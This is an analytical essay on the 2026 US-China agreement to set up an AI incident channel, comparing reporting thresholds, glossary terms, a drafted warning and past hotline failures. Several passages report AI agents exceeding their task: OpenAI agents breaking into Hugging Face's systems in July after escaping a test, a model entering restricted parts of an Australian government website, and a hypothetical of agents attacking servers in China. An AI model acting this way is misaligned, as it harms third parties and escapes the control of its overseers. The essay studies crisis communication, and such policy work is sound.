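Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 put AI back on the official agenda. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving the subject into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The Next Web reported that officials were considering regular talks on AI risk but had no schedule, working group or signed text. The phrase "standard guardrails" came up, but the governments had not publicly agreed on what the guardrails would cover.

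The presidents also endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability", a term in the experts' glossaries. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. The Americans presented a package of deals, while the Chinese presented a doctrine. Liu called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". It may well be useful in a summit statement, but it would be much less so in a warning.

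American officials made a more specific offer in September. On the 16th, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the US was willing to discuss common dangers at talks that weekend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on Sunday the 20th at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them.

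China did not immediately accept the American proposal. The official summary in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, but Stanciuc points out that it did not address the proposal. On Friday 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, but the White House announced one a few hours later.

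The two governments published nearly identical sentences about it. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

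| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Nothing | Nothing |

The different names for AI matter little here because both refer to roughly the same technology. The leaders differed more in what they wanted from the arrangement. During the visit, Xi proposed that the two sides "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the agreement in similar terms in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither "misuse" nor "malicious use" clearly covers a system that breaks into a foreign network against its developer's wishes.

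Each government also had reasons to keep the dialogue limited. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China wants global rules but wants them made mainly at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither position prevents an official from sending a warning. But a written list of events that both countries must report would be a small international rule, so Washington may resist making it detailed and Beijing may prefer to negotiate it elsewhere.

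### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the plan's aim, which is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the governments to compare ways to test advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in charge. Each would also have a direct way to alert the other to serious incidents.

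Bessent first proposed reporting "national security events". The September agreement covered "incidents", with no minimum severity, but by November the threshold had changed and Bessent was describing "serious" incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each government would report incidents involving its own models. Under that rule, the Americans would have no duty to report a Chinese model that criminals were running on computers in Ohio, even though they might be the first to notice it.

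Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Six months earlier the guardrails had been described as "standard", and no one had publicly explained either word.

The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Others cover only "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation". An AI system that chose a supply route without human involvement would violate the first version but not the others. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling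 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither this agreement nor the incident channel. It does quote Xi's wish to keep AI "always" under human control, which goes beyond the earlier concern with misuse. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

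It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. As of the 17th, the governments had not announced a date for it. They may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the session, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Neither government's account of the summit contained any rules for the channel. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

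### Who answers, and what happens next

EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what qualified as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after a warning.

How a message is read depends partly on who receives it. The treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy negotiated the channel, but neither of their offices would normally investigate a break-in at a power company. A cybersecurity official would ask for internet addresses, while a diplomat might first ask whether the message was an apology. The two militaries have agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. If an AI agent disrupted a satellite network that both banks and the Chinese navy use, the Americans would have to choose between the two channels, and choosing the military one might suggest that they knew the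 navy was affected.

A warning could also oblige the receiving government to reply, keep the news secret or hold back from retaliating while the sender investigated. Without an understanding on these points, the sender might fear that the other government would treat an honest warning as a confession. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria for sending and answering warnings, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

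### Incident, serious and reporting threshold

An *incident* can mean an event that caused harm or one that could have. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes the US but not China, calls an event an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard if it could plausibly do so. Under these definitions, an agent that copies itself across the internet but has not yet caused harm is a hazard, so a channel for "incidents" would not cover it.

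Nuclear engineers use "incident" in yet another sense, for the milder events on their seven-level international scale. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and the Chinese version makes the same division with 事件 (incident) and 事故 (accident). A nuclear specialist might therefore take "serious AI incident" to mean something less severe than an accident.

*Serious* refers to how much harm an event has done or could do. A *reporting threshold* is the point at which one government should tell the other about an event. An event can meet the threshold without being serious, because a government may want to hear about a harmless event that looks like an attack. Existing reporting rules set widely different thresholds.

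| Rule | Examples of what triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| European code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days, or 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents | Direct losses of 5 million yuan, or leaked personal data of a million people | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
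| International Health Regulations | "Yes" to any two of four questions about an outbreak | 24 hours after the assessment |

Under these rules, companies or governments report to a regulator or an international body, not to a rival, but the rules suggest what officials in each place consider normal. The Chinese figure of 5 million yuan is about $700,000. Stix and colleagues put the lower limit for loss of control at about $1.4 billion, 2,000 times as much. A Chinese official used to the domestic rule might expect a call about an event that an American using the graded scale would dismiss as a deviation.

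The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that when a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. These deadlines generally run from when somebody becomes aware of the event. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, so a 24-hour rule would have required a report by 21 July, a five-day rule by 25 July and a 15-day rule by 4 August. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out on 13 July. If OpenAI's awareness were instead dated from the monitoring alert of 27 June, a 24-hour rule would have required a warning about two weeks before the break-in. But staff did not think that alert was important enough to stop the test, so they probably would not have thought it important enough to report to Beijing.

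In a 1971 agreement, the American and Soviet governments promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised "or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The government sending the warning did not have to know the cause first. If AI agents entered a foreign network, a similar rule would let officials report it before they knew whether the agents had malfunctioned, followed a criminal's orders or misunderstood their task.

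Borders also make it harder to decide which incidents to report. In the July case, an American company's agents attacked another company's systems, and no Chinese victim is known. In June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. A rule based on damage would favour reporting the July incident, while a rule based on crossing a border would favour reporting the June one.

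Under the health regulations, governments don't have to choose. They ask four questions about an outbreak: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread internationally, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report it if the answer to any two is yes. The first three questions would work for AI with little change, and the fourth could become "Might the other government mistake this for a deliberate attack?" Both OpenAI cases would probably qualify, because both were unexpected and agents with internet access can spread across borders. For the robot that stacked boxes in the wrong aisle, the answer to all four questions would be no.

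A low threshold would produce too many warnings. If each government sent one a day, the staff would soon treat them as routine and might overlook an important one. A high threshold would make warnings less useful, because the other country would probably have noticed an event by the time it had cost $1 billion. Starting with a low threshold seems better, because the two governments have no practice in exchanging such messages and could raise the threshold once they knew how many they were getting. Kyle Chan of Brookings makes a compatible suggestion in EconoTimes, that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although distrust might hinder even that.

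### A "genuine security threat"

The CCTV post from around the start of September drew a different kind of boundary, between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. An AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers is obviously a security threat, while a Chinese company that releases a cheaper model nearly as good as the best American one is a competitor.

Each side had reason to suspect the other of mistaking a safety warning for a trick to help its rival. ChinaTechNews reported that Trump had dismissed fears that AI might destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged slower development, China's leaders and state-backed media called it fearmongering to help America.

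The distinction would help keep trade complaints off the channel. An official could apply it by asking whether something had happened to a computer, a person or a weapon. Neither the release of a new model nor an accusation that a company had copied a rival's technology would meet that test. The American decision to leave chip controls out of the September talks fits this approach, even though Beijing wanted to discuss them.

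Models that are good at hacking are harder to classify. Bessent said in November that criminals or others were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that an American technological lead was the best defence. By that reasoning, releasing a powerful model that anyone can download might be a security threat even before anyone misuses it. CCTV's distinction gives no way to decide such a case. CCTV also said in the same post that Washington should deal with its own companies first, so Beijing could use the word "genuine" to reject American complaints.

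A narrower rule would be easier to apply. The governments could use the incident channel for events and discuss dangerous capabilities in the regular dialogue. If someone used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American water company, the governments would discuss the attack through the channel. They would discuss whether the developer should have released the model at the next meeting of the regular dialogue.

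### A draft warning

Suppose that AI agents get out of a test at an American company and break into computers in China. A tired official in Washington might write this:

1. This is a warning of a serious SI incident.
2. AI agents have escaped from a test at an American company.
3. The company has lost control of the agents.
4. The agents are attacking servers in China.
5. The attack is unintentional, and the situation is now controllable.
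6. We ask you to avoid escalation.

Every line is short and would sound clear to most English speakers, but the experts' glossaries settle the meaning of only one of the main terms, "AI", and only because both definitions cover agents.

| Term | Position in the glossaries | Plain fact to give instead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Left open below the American threshold for a catastrophe | Number of computers and people affected |
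| SI | Defined differently: the Chinese glossary uses it for swarm intelligence | The name of the model and its developer |
| Incident | Left open | What happened, and when it began |
| AI | Settled for this case | None needed |
| Agents | Left open whether many copies are one system or many | Number of copies running |
| Escaped | Left open | Where the copies are running now |
| Lost control | Defined differently | Whether anyone can stop them, and when they last tried |
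| Attacking | Left open for break-ins that damage nothing | Whether the agents read, copied, changed or deleted anything |
| Unintentional | Left open whose intention counts | Who gave the agents their task, and what it was |
| Controllable | Defined differently | Which copies have stopped, and at what time |
| Escalation | Left open: it depends on thresholds that each side may keep secret | The particular action that the sender wants the other side to take or avoid |

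A Chinese official could take "SI" in the first line to mean swarm intelligence, and nothing in the rest of the message would correct the mistake, because hundreds of agents working together look like a swarm.

Lines 3 and 5 seem to contradict each other in Chinese, because an interpreter would naturally use 失控 (out of control) for the agents and 可控 (controllable) for the situation. In line 5, the American writer may mean only that engineers have a plan. But the Chinese definition of controllability includes human responsibility, so a Chinese reader could take the line as both an assurance that the agents have stopped and an admission of American responsibility.

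"Unintentional" is also risky because the American definition of unintentional escalation refers to what a state meant to do. But the agents may have planned the break-in carefully, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Chinese investigators who found a detailed attack plan in the records could conclude that the Americans had lied.

The official could write a message of the same number of lines using almost none of these terms:

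1. At 03:10 UTC on 4 March 2027, AI agents belonging to a company in San Francisco began entering other organisations' computers without permission.
2. They have entered at least 40 computers in China, including 6 at a hospital in Shanghai. A list of addresses is attached.
3. They have copied files. We have not seen them change or delete anything.
4. The company stopped all the copies on its own computers at 09:40 UTC. We do not know whether copies are still running on the 40 computers in China.
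5. The company had told the agents to solve practice exercises. We have found no order from any person to enter these computers.
6. Please disconnect the listed computers. We will write again at 12:00 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new.

The time in the first line needs its time zone. Without it, the two sides would give different dates for the same event, since 03:10 UTC on 4 March is 11:10 that day in Beijing but 22:10 on 3 March in Washington. Quantities are safer in digits than in words, given that the figures in the two versions of the IDAIS London statement don't match.

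Line 4 replaces "lost control" and "controllable" with the information that the Chinese engineers need. They learn that the American company can no longer help with any remaining copies and that they should search their own machines. It would not matter to them whether the event counted as a loss of control under the American glossary, the Chinese one or the graded scale.

Governments have agreed to exchange facts like these before. The US and China are both parties to the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which followed the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to report an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The country must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, and how the situation may develop. The negotiators included assumed causes because a government often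 doesn't know the real cause while an accident is still happening.

Sharing plain facts also carries risks. From the list of addresses, the Chinese government would learn how much the Americans can see of computers in China. If the agents got in through a software flaw that nobody had made public, describing it would help China repair its own systems but also attack American ones. The sender may also have very few facts. For much of July OpenAI could have filled in the name of the model and almost nothing else, so officials would need to be able to write "unknown" on the form without delaying the message.

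The Chinese government would most want to check line 5 but is least able to, because an American intelligence agency that had sent the agents deliberately could write the same sentence. The other lines contain details that can be checked. The hospital can check whether its visitors arrived when the message says they did, and investigators can see whether orders from the company's machines stopped at 09:40. If those details were right, line 5 would be somewhat easier to believe. If they were wrong, the Chinese side would have reason to suspect the whole message.

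## Would agreed definitions help in an emergency?

The plain version of the draft warning leaves out almost every term that the experts have defined, so agreed definitions may seem unnecessary. The best reply is that a tired official will write "lost control" anyway, because it is shorter than a list of facts. For an agreed definition to prevent a disaster at that moment, five things would have to be true:

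1. Some dangerous misunderstandings would come from words.
2. The people on the line would know the agreed meanings.
3. They would learn the facts needed to apply those meanings in time.
4. The other government would believe the message.
5. Somebody would send the message, and somebody would answer it.

If each of the five premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The true figure could be higher because the premises aren't independent: a government that answers is also more likely to believe what it hears. But if the chance of an answer were only 20%, the chance that all five are true couldn't exceed 20%, even with perfect definitions.

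### Misunderstandings that come from words

Andrew Forrest, the dialogue's main donor, defended the first premise at the January 2025 Brookings event. He argued that when decisions are nearly instantaneous, two sides with different vocabularies may act before they understand each other.

The best evidence that agreed definitions help in an emergency comes from aviation. In January 1990, an Avianca airliner from Colombia circled for more than an hour in bad weather before trying to land in New York. The crew asked for "priority" and said they were running out of fuel, but never declared an "emergency", which would have put them at the front of the queue. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 73 people. American investigators listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel among the contributing causes.

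At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew radioed that they were "at take-off". The controller thought their plane was waiting on the runway, but it was already accelerating towards another jumbo jet. The planes collided, and 583 people died. Aviation authorities later told controllers to say "take-off" only when giving or cancelling permission to take off, and to say "departure" otherwise.

Pilots and controllers talk to each other all day, though, and both want the aircraft to land safely. Examples from diplomacy are less convincing. In July 1945, Japan's prime minister answered the Allied demand for surrender with the word *mokusatsu*, which can mean "withhold comment" or "treat with contempt". Newspapers reported a rejection, and nine days later the Americans bombed Hiroshima. But three days before he spoke, American commanders had already received the order to use the bomb, and his government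 wasn't ready to accept the Allied terms anyway.

Differences between the two texts of an 1889 treaty between Italy and Ethiopia did clearer harm. The Amharic text allowed Ethiopia's emperor to use Italian diplomats to deal with other powers, while the Italian text required him to. Italy claimed a protectorate based on its version, and the two countries went to war in 1895. But they had six years to resolve the difference, so this was not a misunderstanding in an emergency.

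There is no well-documented US–China crisis in which a mistranslated term did serious harm, though China's warning before it entered the Korean War looks like a candidate. In October 1950, Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, asked the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, to pass on what China would do if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) gives Zhou's words as 我们要管. The verb 管 can mean anything from managing a matter to interfering in it, and the archive's English summary uses the rather mild "take charge of the issue".

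The warning was no longer vague when it reached Washington. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Panikkar had also cleared up another unclear word on the spot, without an agreed definition. When Zhou said that the Korean affair should be "localised" (地方化), Panikkar asked whether he meant keeping the war south of the parallel or stopping it at once. Zhou replied that he wanted it stopped and foreign troops withdrawn.

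Some disagreements that seem to be about terms are really about values. An American participant in the other US–China Track II dialogue told DefenseScoop (2024) that, during a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official had proposed a 75% safety level. When the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, he asked if the result would be "One dead American?" He may have been joking. Everybody in the room understood the number, and defining "acceptable error rate" couldn't have settled how many accidents to accept.

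### Whether the people on the line would know the meanings

The Brookings–CISS glossaries have 36 terms, which a duty officer could learn in a day. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has done similar work since 1988, exchanging notifications with Moscow in set formats.

That experience is one reason Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest that the State Department could run the American end of an AI channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, would give technical help. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. Karson and Koh also want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies, which would give staff practice using the terms.

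The harder problem is that the officer who takes the call won't be the one who decides how to respond. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, and concludes that none is clearly responsible for either model testing or diplomacy. Responsibility is similarly unclear among China's ministries and security agencies. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to act in a crisis.

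An agreed meaning could get lost between the duty officer and the president. Suppose the two governments adopted the graded scale, and Beijing reported a "bounded loss of control". The officer knows that this means a very costly event that people can still contain, and she reports it correctly in a memo. An adviser shortens the memo, and the president, who has to decide how to respond but has never seen the definition, hears that the Chinese have lost control of an AI.

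Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. This would help the experts find each other but wouldn't shorten the route to the president. A standard form might help more if officials passed up the whole form instead of a summary.

### Whether they would know the facts in time

A victim can often supply some facts within hours, such as which computers somebody entered and when, but the most careful definitions of loss of control depend on facts that become known much later. To apply the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an official must determine that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and on the first day that forecast would be little better than a guess.

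Karson and Koh's definition of an AI incident has the same difficulty. They mean a distinct event in which an AI system endangers life or property and "an urgent large-scale response" is required. The July break-in at Hugging Face may not qualify. They would also send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other channels, but in the first hours the caller may be trying to find out whether another state is behind the attack.

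In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players in an exercise received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure appeared as the exercise went on. Players could agree on the definition of loss of control and still disagree about whether it was happening.

This is an argument for simpler definitions rather than for having no definitions. Officials could, for instance, define an "unauthorised entry" as an AI system running commands on a computer without the owner's permission. The owner could confirm this on the first day, without knowing who had sent the system or whether anyone could stop it. But this definition is so close to a plain description that an official might as well describe what happened.

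### Whether the other side would believe the message

Washington understood Zhou's warning in 1950 but didn't take it seriously enough. Thompson records in *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)* that the State Department passed it to the Army on the day it arrived. American troops crossed the 38th parallel within about a week, and Chinese troops entered the war later in October.

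The messenger was part of the problem. Indian History Collective's *Panikkar’s 1950 Ordeal* recounts that officials in Washington and London called the ambassador "Panicky Panikkar" and suspected him of Communist sympathies. Relaying messages through him was also slow. Panikkar warned Zhou that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, while India would need 18 to receive his telegram and take any effective action. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business.

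A direct line solves both problems. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) points out that Washington never asked Beijing whether to take the indirect warnings seriously. In 2026, Washington could at least use a direct line to ask.

But a direct line raises a new worry that somebody might fake a message. Specialists quoted by the Washington Times (2020) feared that the Chinese or Russian military could imitate a hotline call and give the Pentagon a false sense of security. Codes can show that a message came from the right office, but not that the message is true.

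*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes a hypothetical American autonomous system that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The Americans would want to tell the Chinese military that whatever the system did next was unintended. Even if both sides agreed on exactly what "unintended" means, the Chinese commander would have only the Americans' assurance that the system's actions were unintended.

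An article in China-US Focus argues that where trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear. Clear terms therefore help somewhat, but they do least to clarify the sender's intentions, which matter most to the receiver. Details that the receiver can check probably do more than a shared definition to make a warning credible.

### The record of unanswered calls

The two governments have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence hotline since 2008. Freeman and McFarland give the fullest account of how China has responded to American attempts to communicate in a crisis.

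| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's Foreign Ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador's call |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledge American radio messages, then ignore them |
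| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses Austin's call |

Accounts differ on whether the Americans tried the presidential line in 2001. Karson and Koh write that calls on it went unanswered, while Pacific Forum (2022) says nobody used it. Pacific Forum also quotes Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, as saying that hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms".

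In the hotline failures, the two sides never got far enough to misunderstand each other's terms. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Fortune (2023) that the equipment wasn't at fault either, and that the two countries have fundamentally different views of what such lines are for. Freeman and McFarland use the phrase "seatbelts for speeders" to explain the Chinese view that if a hotline makes American patrols near China safer, the Americans will have less reason to stop them. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and calming it quickly would mean giving up part of that chance.

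Chinese officials also have personal reasons to stay silent. A junior officer who talks to a foreign government risks accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to speak before the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Calls on the defence line also require 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh.

The hotlines may work better than the public record suggests. As Ruhl says, most crisis communications are secret, and governments have less reason to reveal a success than to complain about an unanswered call. A review by Founders Pledge, the charity where Ruhl works, found little empirical evidence either way on whether hotlines prevent disasters. Washington and Moscow did use their hotline dozens of times.

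The 2020 call is the most encouraging precedent for an AI channel, because China wanted the information. Milley reportedly promised his counterpart that if the US were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time". In the failed cases, China was angry at the US and showed it by not answering. A warning that AI agents were inside Chinese hospital computers would be more like the 2020 call, since ignoring it would hurt only China. But if American AI agents had already done the damage, Chinese leaders might refuse to answer, as they did in 1999.

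Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's idea of a text-only line on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could then confirm receipt of a warning without committing anyone to anything. This seems more useful than a better definition, because it addresses an actual reason that messages go unanswered.

### Reasons not to call

The fifth premise also requires that somebody send the warning. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Soviet officials had the terms to describe a nuclear accident, but they didn't want anyone to know about it.

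An AI incident would be easier to hide than a radioactive cloud, and reporting one could also harm the country that does it. Xiao mentions that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies after the release of the Kimi K3 model. If a Chinese model then broke into foreign computers, a Chinese official who reported it would give Bessent a reason to impose sanctions. An American official might worry that a warning would reveal what an unreleased model could do. Neither government can report an incident that a company has hidden from it.

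American aviation partly solved a similar problem by reducing pilots' risk of punishment for reporting their own mistakes. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional mistakes. Washington and Beijing could likewise promise not to base sanctions on a voluntary warning, although neither could force the other to keep that promise. Karson and Koh would make the channel voluntary and keep disputes about blame off it. This would make a warning less risky to send but wouldn't oblige anyone to send one.

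A precise definition can give officials a reason to avoid the term it defines. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide and commits its members to preventing it. During the mass killing in Rwanda in 1994, American officials avoided calling it genocide, partly because they feared that the word would oblige them to act. For weeks, State Department spokespeople said only that "acts of genocide" may have occurred.

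If the two governments had to report every "loss of control", their lawyers would look for reasons why an event didn't qualify. They could argue, for example, that engineers who had failed to monitor a system were never "unable" to direct it. If the duty applied only to events costing at least $1 billion, the first damage estimate might well fall just below that amount to avoid a report. A duty to report anything the other side might mistake for an attack is vaguer, but harder to escape by arguing over a single word.

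### The letter of two sorries

Vagueness helped end a crisis between the US and China in 2001. On 1 April, an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged American plane landed at a Chinese airbase without permission, and China detained its 24 crew members.

China demanded an apology within hours. *How to say 'sorry' in China?* (Seattle Times, 2001) explained that the Chinese word was *daoqian*, which admits fault. Three days later, Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "regret", which translators usually render as *yihan*, a much weaker word. The Americans didn't want to admit wrongdoing, partly because that might imply they should stop the flights. A review of then foreign minister Tang Jiaxuan's memoir, on a University of Notre Dame website, describes how the Chinese rejected a series of American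 drafts that didn't go far enough.

In his final letter of 11 April, *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, Prueher (2001) wrote that he was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and the pilot's family, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not apologise for the collision itself, and he wrote that the full picture of what had happened was "still unclear".

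Each side then published its own translation. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase* reported that the American embassy translated "very sorry" as *feichang baoqian*, while Chinese state media used *shenbiao qianyi*, "to express a profound apology". A Chinese language expert told the newspaper that this phrase was "flexible, fuzzy", but that without the character *qian*, which implies fault, there would have been no way to resolve the dispute. China released the crew. Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation* called such wording "creative ambiguity" and compared it with the two countries' formula on Taiwan.

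A joint glossary could have made the crisis harder to end. Washington couldn't have written "sorry" if the two governments had already agreed that it meant *daoqian*, and Beijing couldn't have accepted the word if they had agreed that it meant *yihan*.

The letter worked because the physical emergency was over. The plane was on the ground, and the two governments had eleven days to argue about blame and national pride. If AI agents were still spreading through a power company's network, engineers would need to know exactly where the agents were. Officials could give those locations precisely and leave the question of fault open.

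### Crisis games with American and Chinese players

A crisis game would be the obvious way to test whether definitions help. At the Brookings event, Jacquelyn Schneider said the dialogue's own games began as simple hypothetical cases and grew more elaborate. Their subjects ranged from accidental attacks by AI-enabled conventional weapons to disinformation and nuclear use. When the experts met in person, she sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same team and had them deal with an AI mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war.

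The participants have described the results only in general terms. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese players, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. Lu also came to think that AI would give commanders better information very fast but also create uncertainties that could cause escalation.

These games were useful conversations, but they don't test the glossary. The players were experts who had known one another for years, and mixed teams remove the suspicion that makes a real crisis dangerous. There is no public evidence of a game in which some American and Chinese teams used agreed definitions and others didn't.

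Such a game would be fairly cheap to run. The organisers could put American and Chinese teams in separate rooms and let them communicate only by short written messages. Some pairs of teams would get a joint glossary, some would get a form for reporting plain facts, and the rest would get neither. Afterwards, the organisers would ask both teams in each pair what had happened and count how often their answers matched. The players should be serving officials if possible, rather than the people who wrote the glossary, who already know what its terms mean.

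### What the experts learn by defining

Dong Ting of CISS makes a more modest claim for the terminology work, one that doesn't depend on the five premises. Dong said the two teams could compare definitions to "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Xu quotes Dong describing the aim as "understanding why we define things differently".

One such difference at the Brookings event concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Ryan Hass, the moderator, had noticed that the Chinese team were more sceptical than the Americans about when AGI would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all, and asked why. Dong attributed this partly to philosophy. According to Dong, Chinese thinkers see intelligence as an endless process of learning from experience, as in a saying about gaining wisdom from setbacks. Western thinkers are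 more willing to believe in knowledge that goes beyond experience, so they find it easier to imagine a finished AGI.

This explanation is sweeping, and it hasn't aged well. By August 2026, Xiao reported that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai, two leading Chinese AI companies, were discussing AGI in public. Changes in the models probably explain this better than Chinese philosophy, which had presumably stayed the same over those 19 months. The observation was still useful in January 2025, because a Chinese official might then have been indifferent to an American's warning about AGI. Any account of the two sides' beliefs about AI needs frequent updating.

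Schneider found something similar while preparing the games. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed which dangers each team took most seriously. Each side could learn from this without accepting the other's fears. An American who knows that Chinese experts put leaked weapons knowledge under 失控 (loss of control) will ask a better question when the word comes up in a crisis.

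### Getting it to the person who answers

That American may not be the one on the phone, however. Track II participants do sometimes reach the right people. Freeman and McFarland give them part of the credit for the successful call of 2020, because unofficial channels had told American defence officials that China feared an attack. But that message was simple and urgent, and the reasons why two groups of scholars define "controllability" differently are much harder to pass on in informal conversation.

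The Chinese experts may find it even harder, despite their ties to military universities. Freeman and McFarland describe a system built to send information down rather than up. In Washington, the obstacle is turnover. An official who has learned the differences may leave at the next election, and two institutions that used to preserve such knowledge, the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace, have been gutted or shut.

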